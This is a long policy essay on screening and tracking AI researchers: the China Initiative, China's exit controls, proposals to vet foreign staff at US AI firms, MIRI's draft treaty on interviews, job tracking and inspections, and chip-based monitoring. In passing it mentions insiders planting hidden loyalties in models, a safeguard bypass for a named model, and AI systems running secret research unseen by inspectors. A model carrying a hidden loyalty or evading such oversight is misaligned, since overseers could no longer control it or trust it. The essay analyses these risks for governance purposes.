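*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that investigators openly examined about 150 academics and charged about two dozen. The scientists were usually accused of failing to disclose ties to a Chinese institution when applying for a federal grant. Funding agencies have good reasons to ask about such ties, but failing to disclose them is not espionage.

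FBI agents followed Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his son for nearly two years without showing that he was a spy. Prosecutors then charged him with hiding from NASA his work for a Chinese university. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021. The University of Tennessee had fired him by then but later offered him his job back.

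Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all the charges before trial. In Bloomberg's *DOJ Ends Trump’s Troubled ‘China Initiative’ After Failures, Criticism* (2022), he said he would "never be the same Gang Chen again".

Prosecutors did win some academic cases. *DOJ Kills the China Initiative*, an article in the Michigan Star, a conservative news site that opposed ending the programme, cites the conviction of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in December 2021. A jury found that he had lied about his links to a Chinese university and recruitment scheme and had not declared the income. Lieber is not of Chinese descent, so investigators who looked only at ancestry would have missed him.

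The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022, after losing several prominent cases against scientists of Chinese origin, according to Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats* (2022). Olsen, who headed the department's national security division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). He said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to the country. He said his division would now supervise academic cases and consider whether a civil penalty would be enough. The House of Representatives voted to revive the programme in September 2024, but the bill did not become law.

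### Fear and departures

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The journal PNAS published the final study in 2023.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
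| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (among those who had received one) | 45% |
| Were afraid to do research | 42% |

These figures are probably too high for the whole group. Xie and colleagues ran the survey on behalf of an organisation founded in response to Chen's arrest, and they could not draw a random sample. They warn that the likely biases would exaggerate the programme's harm, although two similar surveys gave consistent results. Respondents also had other reasons to be afraid. As reasons for feeling unsafe, 67 per cent chose government investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hate and violence.

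Scientists who think about leaving may not leave, so the researchers also looked for actual departures. They searched a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who had first published in the United States and later gave an address abroad. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study, reports that 19,955 such scientists left between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, with a 75 per cent increase after the programme began.

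If that increase compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7 per cent a year before the China Initiative and about 20 per cent a year during it. Had the earlier trend continued, roughly 1,800 scientists would have left in 2021, about 800 fewer than did. The Initiative can't account for all 800, because the pandemic and the rise in anti-Asian hostility happened in the same years, and Chinese institutions were offering growing research budgets and attractive salaries. The acceleration is still consistent with what the scientists said about their fears.

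The reluctance to apply for federal grants could also weaken oversight, because these grants come with disclosure rules and scientists who switch to private money may tell the government less about their work. Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. Investigations can also affect people who are never suspects. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, which examined inquiries by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, found that scientific output and collaboration can be very sensitive to political pressure.

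### The case for the programme

Defenders can point to well-documented espionage by the Chinese state. Olsen cited four recent prosecutions for spying to obtain government and military secrets, and said Chinese agents had stolen semiconductor technology and seeds developed over years of pharmaceutical research. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology. Xu had cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation. The engineer then helped the FBI arrange a meeting in Belgium, where police arrested Xu.

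Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial for the Science journals, that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, that trade secrets had reached China early. That criticism fits the university cases much better than the company cases. Xu's case began with an approach to a particular engineer, and the FBI could have pursued it without investigating professors' grant forms.

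Defenders' stronger argument for paying attention to family ties is that China can coerce people who have no wish to spy. Prosecutors say Chinese officials pursuing one man in the United States threatened his daughter on social media and brought his elderly father from China to warn him that his family would suffer if he did not return. An honest AI researcher with parents in Shanghai might face similar pressure to copy a file.

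But a researcher in that position needs to feel safe telling the FBI about the threat. Olsen said a loss of trust could harm national security by alienating the communities that the Chinese government targets. If a programme treats such people as suspects, investigators may therefore lose their best source of information, much as monitoring can deter whistleblowers.

### China's limits on its own researchers

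China has published some of its travel controls. Rules from the State Council, the country's cabinet, took effect on 15 September 2026. ABC News reports that authorities can impose exit bans on citizens who break technology import or export rules and endanger industrial or technological security. People who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers.

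The evidence for stricter controls on AI researchers comes from press reports that cite unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that the parent company of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was holding some employees' passports.

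Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to go abroad. China already had such limits for important university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, as 吳 (2026) explains in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. According to another Newtalk report, the requirement is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers.

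These reports are consistent with one another, but they describe restrictions that go much further than the published rules. The rules allow officials to punish people who have broken the law, whereas the reported approval system restricts people who have done nothing wrong, and relatives who may know nothing about AI. The sources expect the list of restricted people to grow.

The controls are meant to prevent leaks and the loss of talent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that Chinese officials became more worried after the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. China blocked the deal in April 2026. A travel restriction might stop an engineer from taking a method to Meta, but it would not stop them from planting a hidden loyalty in a model at home.

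Requiring permission to leave might also backfire. InternetUA repeats Bloomberg's suggestion that Chinese specialists with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. The most mobile researchers could therefore leave before they become important enough to need permission.

### Proposals to vet foreign staff at American AI companies

In June 2026 the US government briefly cut off foreign employees' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

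In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it understood the order to stem from concern about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Nothing the employees had done prompted the order. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

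Officials considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on the national security law website Just Security. They left the idea out of an executive order in June after companies objected. In a memorandum that month, the president instead told security agencies to help willing companies protect their models, including by helping to vet staff.

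US Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the GATE Act to limit access to the national laboratories by people from hostile countries. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals made over 5,000 visits in the 2025 financial year, which the senators called "systemic exposure". They also cited China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. That law is a reason to worry about coercion, but the number of visits does not show whether any visitor took anything.

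Opponents of exclusion argue that it would damage American research. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are American citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would affect a smaller share, but it could still remove people companies would struggle to replace. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, calls nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm" and proposes specific safeguards for clearly defined sensitive work.

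Just Security recommends a similar compromise, based on the plans that defence and semiconductor companies already use to control access to restricted technology. Under American export rules, showing such technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. The amount of vetting would depend on what an employee could do:

| Access | Suggested vetting |
|---|---|
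| Most jobs | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Using unreleased models, or testing them for biological or cyber dangers | Travel, contacts and financial ties that suggest a risk of leaks |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and continuous checks |

Like the tiered rules for pathogens, this plan reserves the closest checks for a few jobs, so it is more sensible than a ban. But nationality would still affect the decision. Someone who grew up in China is much more likely to have relatives there and to visit them regularly, so a review of contacts and travel would often single out the same people. If companies reviewed only foreign employees, they would miss Americans with access to the same weights. Some Chinese nationals would also still need export licences, and companies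 might have to exclude them from certain weapons-related tests.

California law entitles employees to request certain background reports compiled by outside firms. A security specialist told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources. But an employee who could not see the evidence would find it very hard to correct a mistake, whereas Hu and Chen at least had lawyers who could challenge the accusations against them.

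### Why nationality is a poor test

Nationality might be a useful statistical clue and still be a bad way to choose suspects. Suppose a quarter of the staff at the imaginary company with 5,000 employees and five offenders are foreign nationals, and four of the offenders are among them. A foreign employee would then be 12 times as likely as an American to be an offender. Even so, 1,246 of the 1,250 foreign employees would be innocent, and watching only them would miss the fifth offender. The polygraph at its sensitive setting would also catch four offenders, but with about 800 false alarms instead of 1,246.

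Assuming that four of the five are foreign is generous even if they are spies. In 2019 US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, one of them an American citizen, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90 per cent certain that China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if he is right, a company cannot use his estimate to work out which employees to suspect. The convicted Google engineer and the accused OpenAI engineer are both foreign nationals, but in both cases the company got its useful evidence from records made by its own systems and cameras.

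There is little reason to expect nationality to help identify who might design a rogue AI. The interns and engineers in the Chinese sabotage cases worked in their own country, and Bruce Ivins was an American who worked for the US Army. A chief executive who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty could be a citizen of any country, including the one that vets the staff.

Excluding scientists can also make them harder to watch. The Federation of American Scientists argues that researchers who lose federal funding over their affiliations still have their ideas and a reason to look for money elsewhere, and that a rare unscrupulous one might approach a hostile government. Of the scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States in 2021, 67 per cent went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from 48 per cent in 2010. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los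 Angeles, now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Lieber took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

This matters even if none of these scientists has bad intentions. An American company can check the work of its researchers, and American regulators can question their colleagues. The company and the regulators would have much less access to a laboratory in Beijing, whatever rules the Chinese government applied there.

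## A draft treaty that would track AI researchers

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would let American regulators question an AI researcher in Beijing and Chinese officials question one in San Francisco, which neither can do now. MIRI believes that building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

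The United States and China would lead the treaty's members and form its first Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Several articles limit AI chips and training runs. Articles VIII to X cover research and researchers, because better methods can make AI more capable without more chips. Anyone who secretly continued the forbidden research would be engaged in rogue design, even if they expected the result to benefit everyone.

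### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to build it
- methods of training a model across scattered sites, or of evading the treaty's limits on training
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
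- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would have a Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, to classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent prohibited research and stop anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list of banned activities is long because a company in one country might employ someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, in which case all three governments would be responsible.

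Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal unless it advanced general abilities towards superintelligence.

### Interviews, job records and auditors

Under Article IX, each country would assign a national agency to keep in contact with researchers and organisations whose work comes close to the restricted kinds. The agency would explain the rules and impose penalties severe enough to deter violations. The draft does not specify the penalties, but its notes mention imprisonment under American nuclear secrecy law and suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

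The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. For instance, a hospital team might work out how to train its diagnostic model on a tenth of the usual data, then realise that the method would work for any model.

Countries would also want to check on one another. The draft suggests three methods, each with an obvious way around it:

| Method | Who it covers | How a secret project might evade it |
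|---|---|---|
| Interviews by American and Chinese officials | People who used to do restricted research or now work in a neighbouring field | Coach them, or recruit people the officials don't know about |
| Employment tracking | The same people | Give them a convincing cover job |
| Embedded auditors | Selected organisations, such as former AI developers | Do the work somewhere else |

The interviews and employment tracking could apply to people because of research that was legal when they did it. A former OpenAI engineer could still be on the list after leaving AI for unrelated work.

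Article IX of an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have monitored researchers' "whereabouts" as well as their employment. That version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The November text leaves out whereabouts, which makes it less intrusive but also makes it easier for researchers to hide prohibited work behind a cover job.

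Employment records can still expose a project when well-known people disappear from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. Under a research ban, every law-abiding scientist would stop publishing on the forbidden topics, so that would no longer be suspicious, but an unexplained change of job might be.

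Like whistleblowing, interviews should work better against large projects than small ones, because more people could give something away. But if a government taught everyone the same cover story, 100 interviews might reveal little more than one.

MIRI's Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft, has openly acknowledged these problems. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the final text came out, Scher (2025) called verification of a research ban a "question mark" and his list of methods a "kitchen sink approach". His later catalogue of methods adds sting operations and secure workplaces without personal phones. Both would be much more intrusive than an occasional interview.

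### Asylum and inspections at a day's notice

Article X would protect people who report secret chips, training runs or research, along with relatives and close associates who helped them or are in danger because of the report. Member countries would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection, provide travel documents and help them travel safely. Confidentiality agreements could not bar anyone from reporting.

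The United States has passed laws to take in people with dangerous knowledge before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring up to 100 defectors a year into the country with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But according to the draft's notes, countries might have to amend refugee law before someone could qualify for asylum by reporting an AI project.

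Two of the article's requirements also conflict, which could endanger the whistleblowers it is meant to protect. The technical body must keep their identities secret except when disclosure is strictly necessary, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret project run by the Chinese government, the technical body would have to pass the report to that government. An anonymous report would be safer, but if only a dozen people knew about the project, the details could still reveal who wrote it. The engineer might do better to contact the Americans directly, which the article also protects.

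Any member country could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until they arrived, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove a rack of chips, but the staff would still have up to a day to delete files. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

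Because the council has to be unanimous, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. The earlier version had a 15-member council that could approve inspections by majority vote. MIRI borrowed the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the host country no right to refuse them. Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

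MIRI's case for a small council is that the two countries dominate AI and that an agreement with few decision-makers is easier to adapt. Such a council is a reasonable way to update technical limits, but it gives the two governments best able to run a secret project a veto over inspections.

A government might hesitate to use the veto because doing so would arouse suspicion. Another article would let countries respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. But a government might refuse to admit inspectors to protect legitimate military secrets at the site, and its rival could mistake the refusal for a sign of guilt.

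### How many researchers there are

Tracking individual researchers is more practical if there are few of them. The table shows MIRI's estimates for several overlapping groups. The last column assumes that each interview occupies two inspectors for a day, including preparation, and that an inspector works 220 days a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Basis for the estimate | Inspectors needed to interview everyone once a year |
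|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common opinion, and one laboratory head's guess | About 5 for 500 people |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Lists of contributors to leading models | 45 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | An estimate of attendance | 640 |
| Employees of the main hardware companies | 1 million | Total staff of ten companies | 9,100 |
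| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of an AI website and students on an online course | 91,000 for 10 million people |

To estimate the number of staff at top companies, MIRI added up the contributors credited on six models. Google's Gemini 1.5 had 1,135, Meta's Llama 3 had 559, OpenAI's GPT-5 had 470, and three Chinese models had 544 between them. MIRI nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies that publish too little information, including Anthropic and xAI.

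A list of credits gives a rough idea of the scale, but it can omit important staff and include people who did very little. The estimate of hundreds of critical people is even weaker. It relies partly on David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. Many others might be able to do this if someone gave them the chance.

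In his August 2025 talk, Scher put the technical staff of top companies at 1,000 or 2,000. By June 2026 he considered tens of thousands a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant to frontier research. The later figure may not be a correction, because the two estimates count different groups, but a monitoring agency would have to decide which group to cover.

It could certainly cover the 5,000. The United Nations had 111 weapons inspectors in Iraq in January 2003, and on the table's assumptions a team that size could interview about 12,000 researchers a year. Several hundred inspectors could cover all the conference attendees, and tracking jobs would take less work than interviewing people. Covering everyone with basic skills would be hopeless because it would mean watching a population the size of a country.

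Tracking could miss people nobody thought to watch. MIRI expects a determined intelligence agency to notice most large projects, but admits that a few researchers using ordinary hardware might develop a new approach to AI undetected. A government could also recruit recent graduates who had never worked for a leading company.

MIRI hopes the law would stop most researchers without anyone having to catch them. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. That would be equivalent to 50 to 500 of the 5,000 staff continuing full-time, and the upper figure is about the number of people MIRI considers critical. But they would be scattered and short of chips, so they would probably achieve much less than the same number do now.

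### Private interviews with Iraq's scientists

The United Nations tried interviews under much harder conditions in Iraq. In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to speak to Iraqi weapons scientists in private, inside or outside the country, but the inspectors struggled to get them to talk.

The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (2003), reported that by 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC, the UN commission looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, had asked 16 Iraqis for private interviews and obtained none. One man arrived with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. MEED's *Blix and El-Baradei brief UN on weapons inspections process* reports that an Iraqi official in charge of monitoring said nobody was prepared to be interviewed abroad.

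Iraq had reportedly discouraged private interviews but relented by mid-February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. UN News's *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes interviews with a senior scientist, a missile expert and a chemical engineer. The interviews lasted two and a half to four hours, with no Iraqi witness present.

The IAEA interviewed 17 people about Iraq's nuclear work. At first the interviewees refused to speak without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked for a recording, and eventually two spoke with neither an observer nor a recording. The agency said most of the interviews had significantly improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities. But in March, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that it was difficult to rule out undue influence while the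 scientists were still in Iraq.

The inspectors left on 18 March, the day before the American-led invasion began. Searchers later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme. So many of the scientists who had refused to speak privately may have had little to hide. They may have feared their own government, or that it would suspect them of saying too much. Yet Britain's foreign secretary had declared in January that Iraq was clearly in breach of the resolution, and a government that already expects to find weapons can mistake a witness's reluctance for guilt.

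The draft treaty could recreate this problem, because it would let a researcher's home country oversee the interview. A Chinese researcher would be unlikely to reveal a secret state project in front of a Chinese official, and so would an American in front of an FBI agent. MIRI has a good reason for the rule, which is to stop foreign interviewers from threatening or recruiting people. A lawyer chosen by the researcher could provide much of that protection without reporting to the government.

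Interviews would be more useful if a company were breaking the rules and its government wanted to find out. Employees could then speak without defying the state, and inspectors could check their answers against the company's records. Inspectors in Iraq carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites in less than four months, which gave them plenty of evidence to check interviews against. Twenty challenge inspections a year would provide much less, although the treaty would also allow regular monitoring of declared data centres.

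### Civilian work for Soviet weapons scientists

MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, as a precedent for tracking researchers' jobs. State funding for Russian science had fallen by 75 per cent in three years, and Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. The centre helped these scientists find peaceful research. This is a better precedent for paying researchers than for tracking them, because a funding body mainly knows about the people it funds.

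Western governments knew little about many of the others. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director, wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 because he was desperate for work.

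Knowledge can also leave a country while the expert stays. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the danger had increasingly shifted from emigration to the training of foreign specialists at institutions in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students in St Petersburg on national security grounds. An AI researcher could similarly keep an approved job and advise a secret team in the evenings without anything unusual appearing in the employment record.

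The best evidence for funding scientists comes from a survey by Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. They asked more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists in Russia whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. About a fifth said they would. Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, gives the figures for people with and without Western grants:

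| Group | Would consider moving |
|---|---|
| Had received a Western grant | 12% |
| Had never received one | 25% |

If the grants caused the whole difference, there would be one fewer scientist willing to go for roughly every eight grants. Ball concluded that the programmes worked, and recipients were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants. But scientists who win Western grants may already have better prospects or closer ties to the West, and the survey recorded only what people said they would consider.

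The sample also had an important gap, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. A US State Department programme that supported the centre funded the survey, so the sponsor had an interest in a favourable result. The findings may still be right, but an independent survey of nuclear weapons scientists would have been much more convincing.

An AI research ban would create a similar employment problem for people with far higher salaries. Paying 5,000 researchers $500,000 a year to do something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, which the two richest countries could afford. This could dissuade people who mainly wanted an income or an interesting job. It would be less likely to dissuade someone who believed that superintelligence would cure diseases and that people were dying because of the ban.

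Most of the Russian scientists surveyed supported controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. AI researchers might also accept some restrictions if they believed the danger was real. Many do not believe it is, and those who disagree most strongly may be the most likely to continue their research in secret.

### Ideas that are secret from birth

The treaty's limits on publication resemble an American rule known as "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is automatically secret unless officials release it. This includes information that private citizens work out for themselves.

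The main test of the rule came in 1979, when The Progressive, an American magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication. After another publication printed similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. Scher explained in his talk that the case never produced a ruling that other courts must follow. More than 70 years after Congress passed the law, nobody can be sure the law is compatible with the constitutional right to free speech.

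In the 1990s the US government used export controls to restrict the publication of encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. Scher points out that the appeals court's decision did not become a strong precedent either, though people often cite the case as proof that computer code is protected speech.

The Progressive case also shows how hard it is to keep a scientific secret. Howard Morland wrote the article from public sources and interviews, without a security clearance. Building a bomb would still have required plutonium or enriched uranium and a great deal of engineering, whereas using an AI method may require only code and chips that somebody already owns.

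AI secrets would also be harder to contain than nuclear secrets because private companies and universities in many countries already know how to build advanced AI, whereas the American government controlled most nuclear weapons research from the start. MIRI acknowledges that this makes a ban difficult. A secrecy rule could slow the spread of new methods, but thousands of people would still know the existing ones.

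### Free speech and vague limits

A ban on teaching and publishing certain research would invite a legal challenge in the United States, where a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Scher replies that banning AI research is "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid people to develop biological weapons or share certain technical information with foreigners. He also mentions less coercive methods, such as the voluntary limits on genetic engineering that biologists agreed to at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the US government's 2014 pause in funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous.

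These examples show that a government can forbid dangerous acts and that scientists sometimes restrain themselves, but not that a government can forbid a lecture on mathematics. An American ban would have a better chance in court if it covered running particular experiments rather than discussing their results. If a court struck down part of the law, China might accuse the United States of cheating, even though the American government had tried to comply with the treaty.

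The limits on research are also vague, because Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", which two honest experts could interpret differently. Article VIII of the earlier version was clearer but far broader, covering any new training method that improved frontier models' abilities or efficiency, as well as all research into types of AI beyond machine learning. A LessWrong post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, argues that a ban should set precise limits on the steps that lead to danger, as nuclear treaties do, because otherwise companies will satisfy the wording while ignoring its purpose.

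MIRI proposes that the Research Controls division interpret the rules, answer questions and update the definitions. This would help researchers who want to obey, because they could ask before starting a project, but it would help much less with catching those who don't. An interviewer who asks whether someone has done anything to "significantly increase" AI's abilities would have the same problem as a polygraph examiner who asks a vague question. Scher acknowledges that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and he leaves others to decide what to restrict.

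The division could publish a list of specific forbidden experiments and revise it every few months. Some dangerous ideas would fall outside the list, but researchers would know what they must not do, and a court could decide whether they had done it.

### Abuse by governments

MIRI accepts that governments could misuse a system for tracking researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because a private company might build a superintelligence that answered to perhaps one to ten people. It also suggests shared international control, narrow legal powers and public information about how governments use those powers.

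The first reply is a good argument for a treaty if one accepts that superintelligence is close and could be controlled by a few people, but it doesn't support every part of the treaty. To justify tracking researchers, MIRI would have to show that tracking adds enough protection, beyond what the limits on chips provide, to outweigh the harm to the people on the list.

Shared control may not help those people either. The council's two initial members would be rivals, each with a reason to demand closer surveillance of the other's researchers. Neither would have much reason to defend a Chinese scientist against the Chinese agency that kept the list. China already restricts travel by some of its AI staff, and the treaty could give it an internationally approved reason to watch them more closely. Article IX doesn't mention any way for a researcher to appeal.

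In *New Report*, which announced the draft, MIRI promised a further post on the risk of authoritarianism. By late November 2026, MIRI had published posts on secret projects, countries outside the treaty and limits on training, but its team's blog listed none devoted to that risk.

The length of the halt makes the omission more serious. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the book's website, says that monitoring neither can nor should be permanent, and that keeping humanity at its present stage forever would probably require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". But monitoring during a 30-year halt could cover most of a young researcher's career. The draft provides for a review of the treaty every three years but doesn't specify when an individual would come off the list. A fixed limit, such as five years after someone leaves the field, would reduce the harm and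 let inspectors concentrate on people with up-to-date skills.

### Political will and the time it takes

Neither government has agreed to anything like this treaty, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says political support can appear suddenly after a crisis or a change in public opinion. It proposes starting with easier steps, in which the two countries would set up secure channels between officials, tell each other about major training runs, and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then test ways of checking compliance before agreeing to binding limits.

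There has been some movement towards cooperation. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a letter in which people building frontier models urged the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, without saying how. In October 2026 MIRI updated a collection of Chinese statements showing interest in global AI governance. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes giving China equal access to chips if it bans AI systems from improving themselves. None of this shows that the US or Chinese government would let the other question its scientists.

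MIRI is right that attitudes can change quickly, and the early steps would be worthwhile even if the treaty never followed. But waiting for a crisis would make tracking researchers less useful, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. If governments signed the treaty only after AI could do the research alone, an inspector could interview every researcher on the list and still miss a secret project run by AI systems. The inspector would need to know what those systems were doing, and so which chips they were running on.

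## Plans that monitor chips in place of people

Some writers would monitor chips instead of researchers. They reason that training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so a government that controls the chips doesn't need to know what each expert is doing. If they are right, society could get much of the protection without most of the harm that counts against the fifth premise.

### A cap on computation

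The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such a plan in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Governments would forbid anyone to put more than 10²⁷ FLOP into an AI model, ten times the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. They would also forbid running a model faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 H100s. Companies would have to report any model above a hundredth of either limit.

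The chips themselves would help enforce the cap. Most modern phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved operating systems and makes a stolen phone useless to the thief. An AI chip could similarly report its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop after a set amount of work and stay off until a regulator renewed its licence. It could also produce a cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model.

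Aguirre says this would not require "privacy-shattering surveillance", because a handful of large companies could verify compliance for the whole world. Inspectors could receive measurements of how much work the chips were doing without seeing any data or models.

### Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's lifelong promise not to criticise it, now leads a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course Plan A and recommends it rather than predicting it.

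The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both countries could inspect. Companies would keep training better models, but only up to a limit that the governments raised together. Nearly all the research would be public.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, defends these rules in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as drug factories and pharmacies do for addictive medicines. He thinks this would make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated but have little effect on anyone else. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because pharmacies also record each sale of these medicines in a database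 that every doctor in the state can search.

### Why chips are easier to find than people

A researcher can teach someone a method in an afternoon, but making another chip requires one of the most complex factories in the world. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that the high-end chips used in AI data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023. Rules for these chips therefore need not affect ordinary computers.

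Most AI chips are in large data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. Altogether, the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for specialised AI chips. Alexander cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest successful training run across scattered sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used specialised chips.

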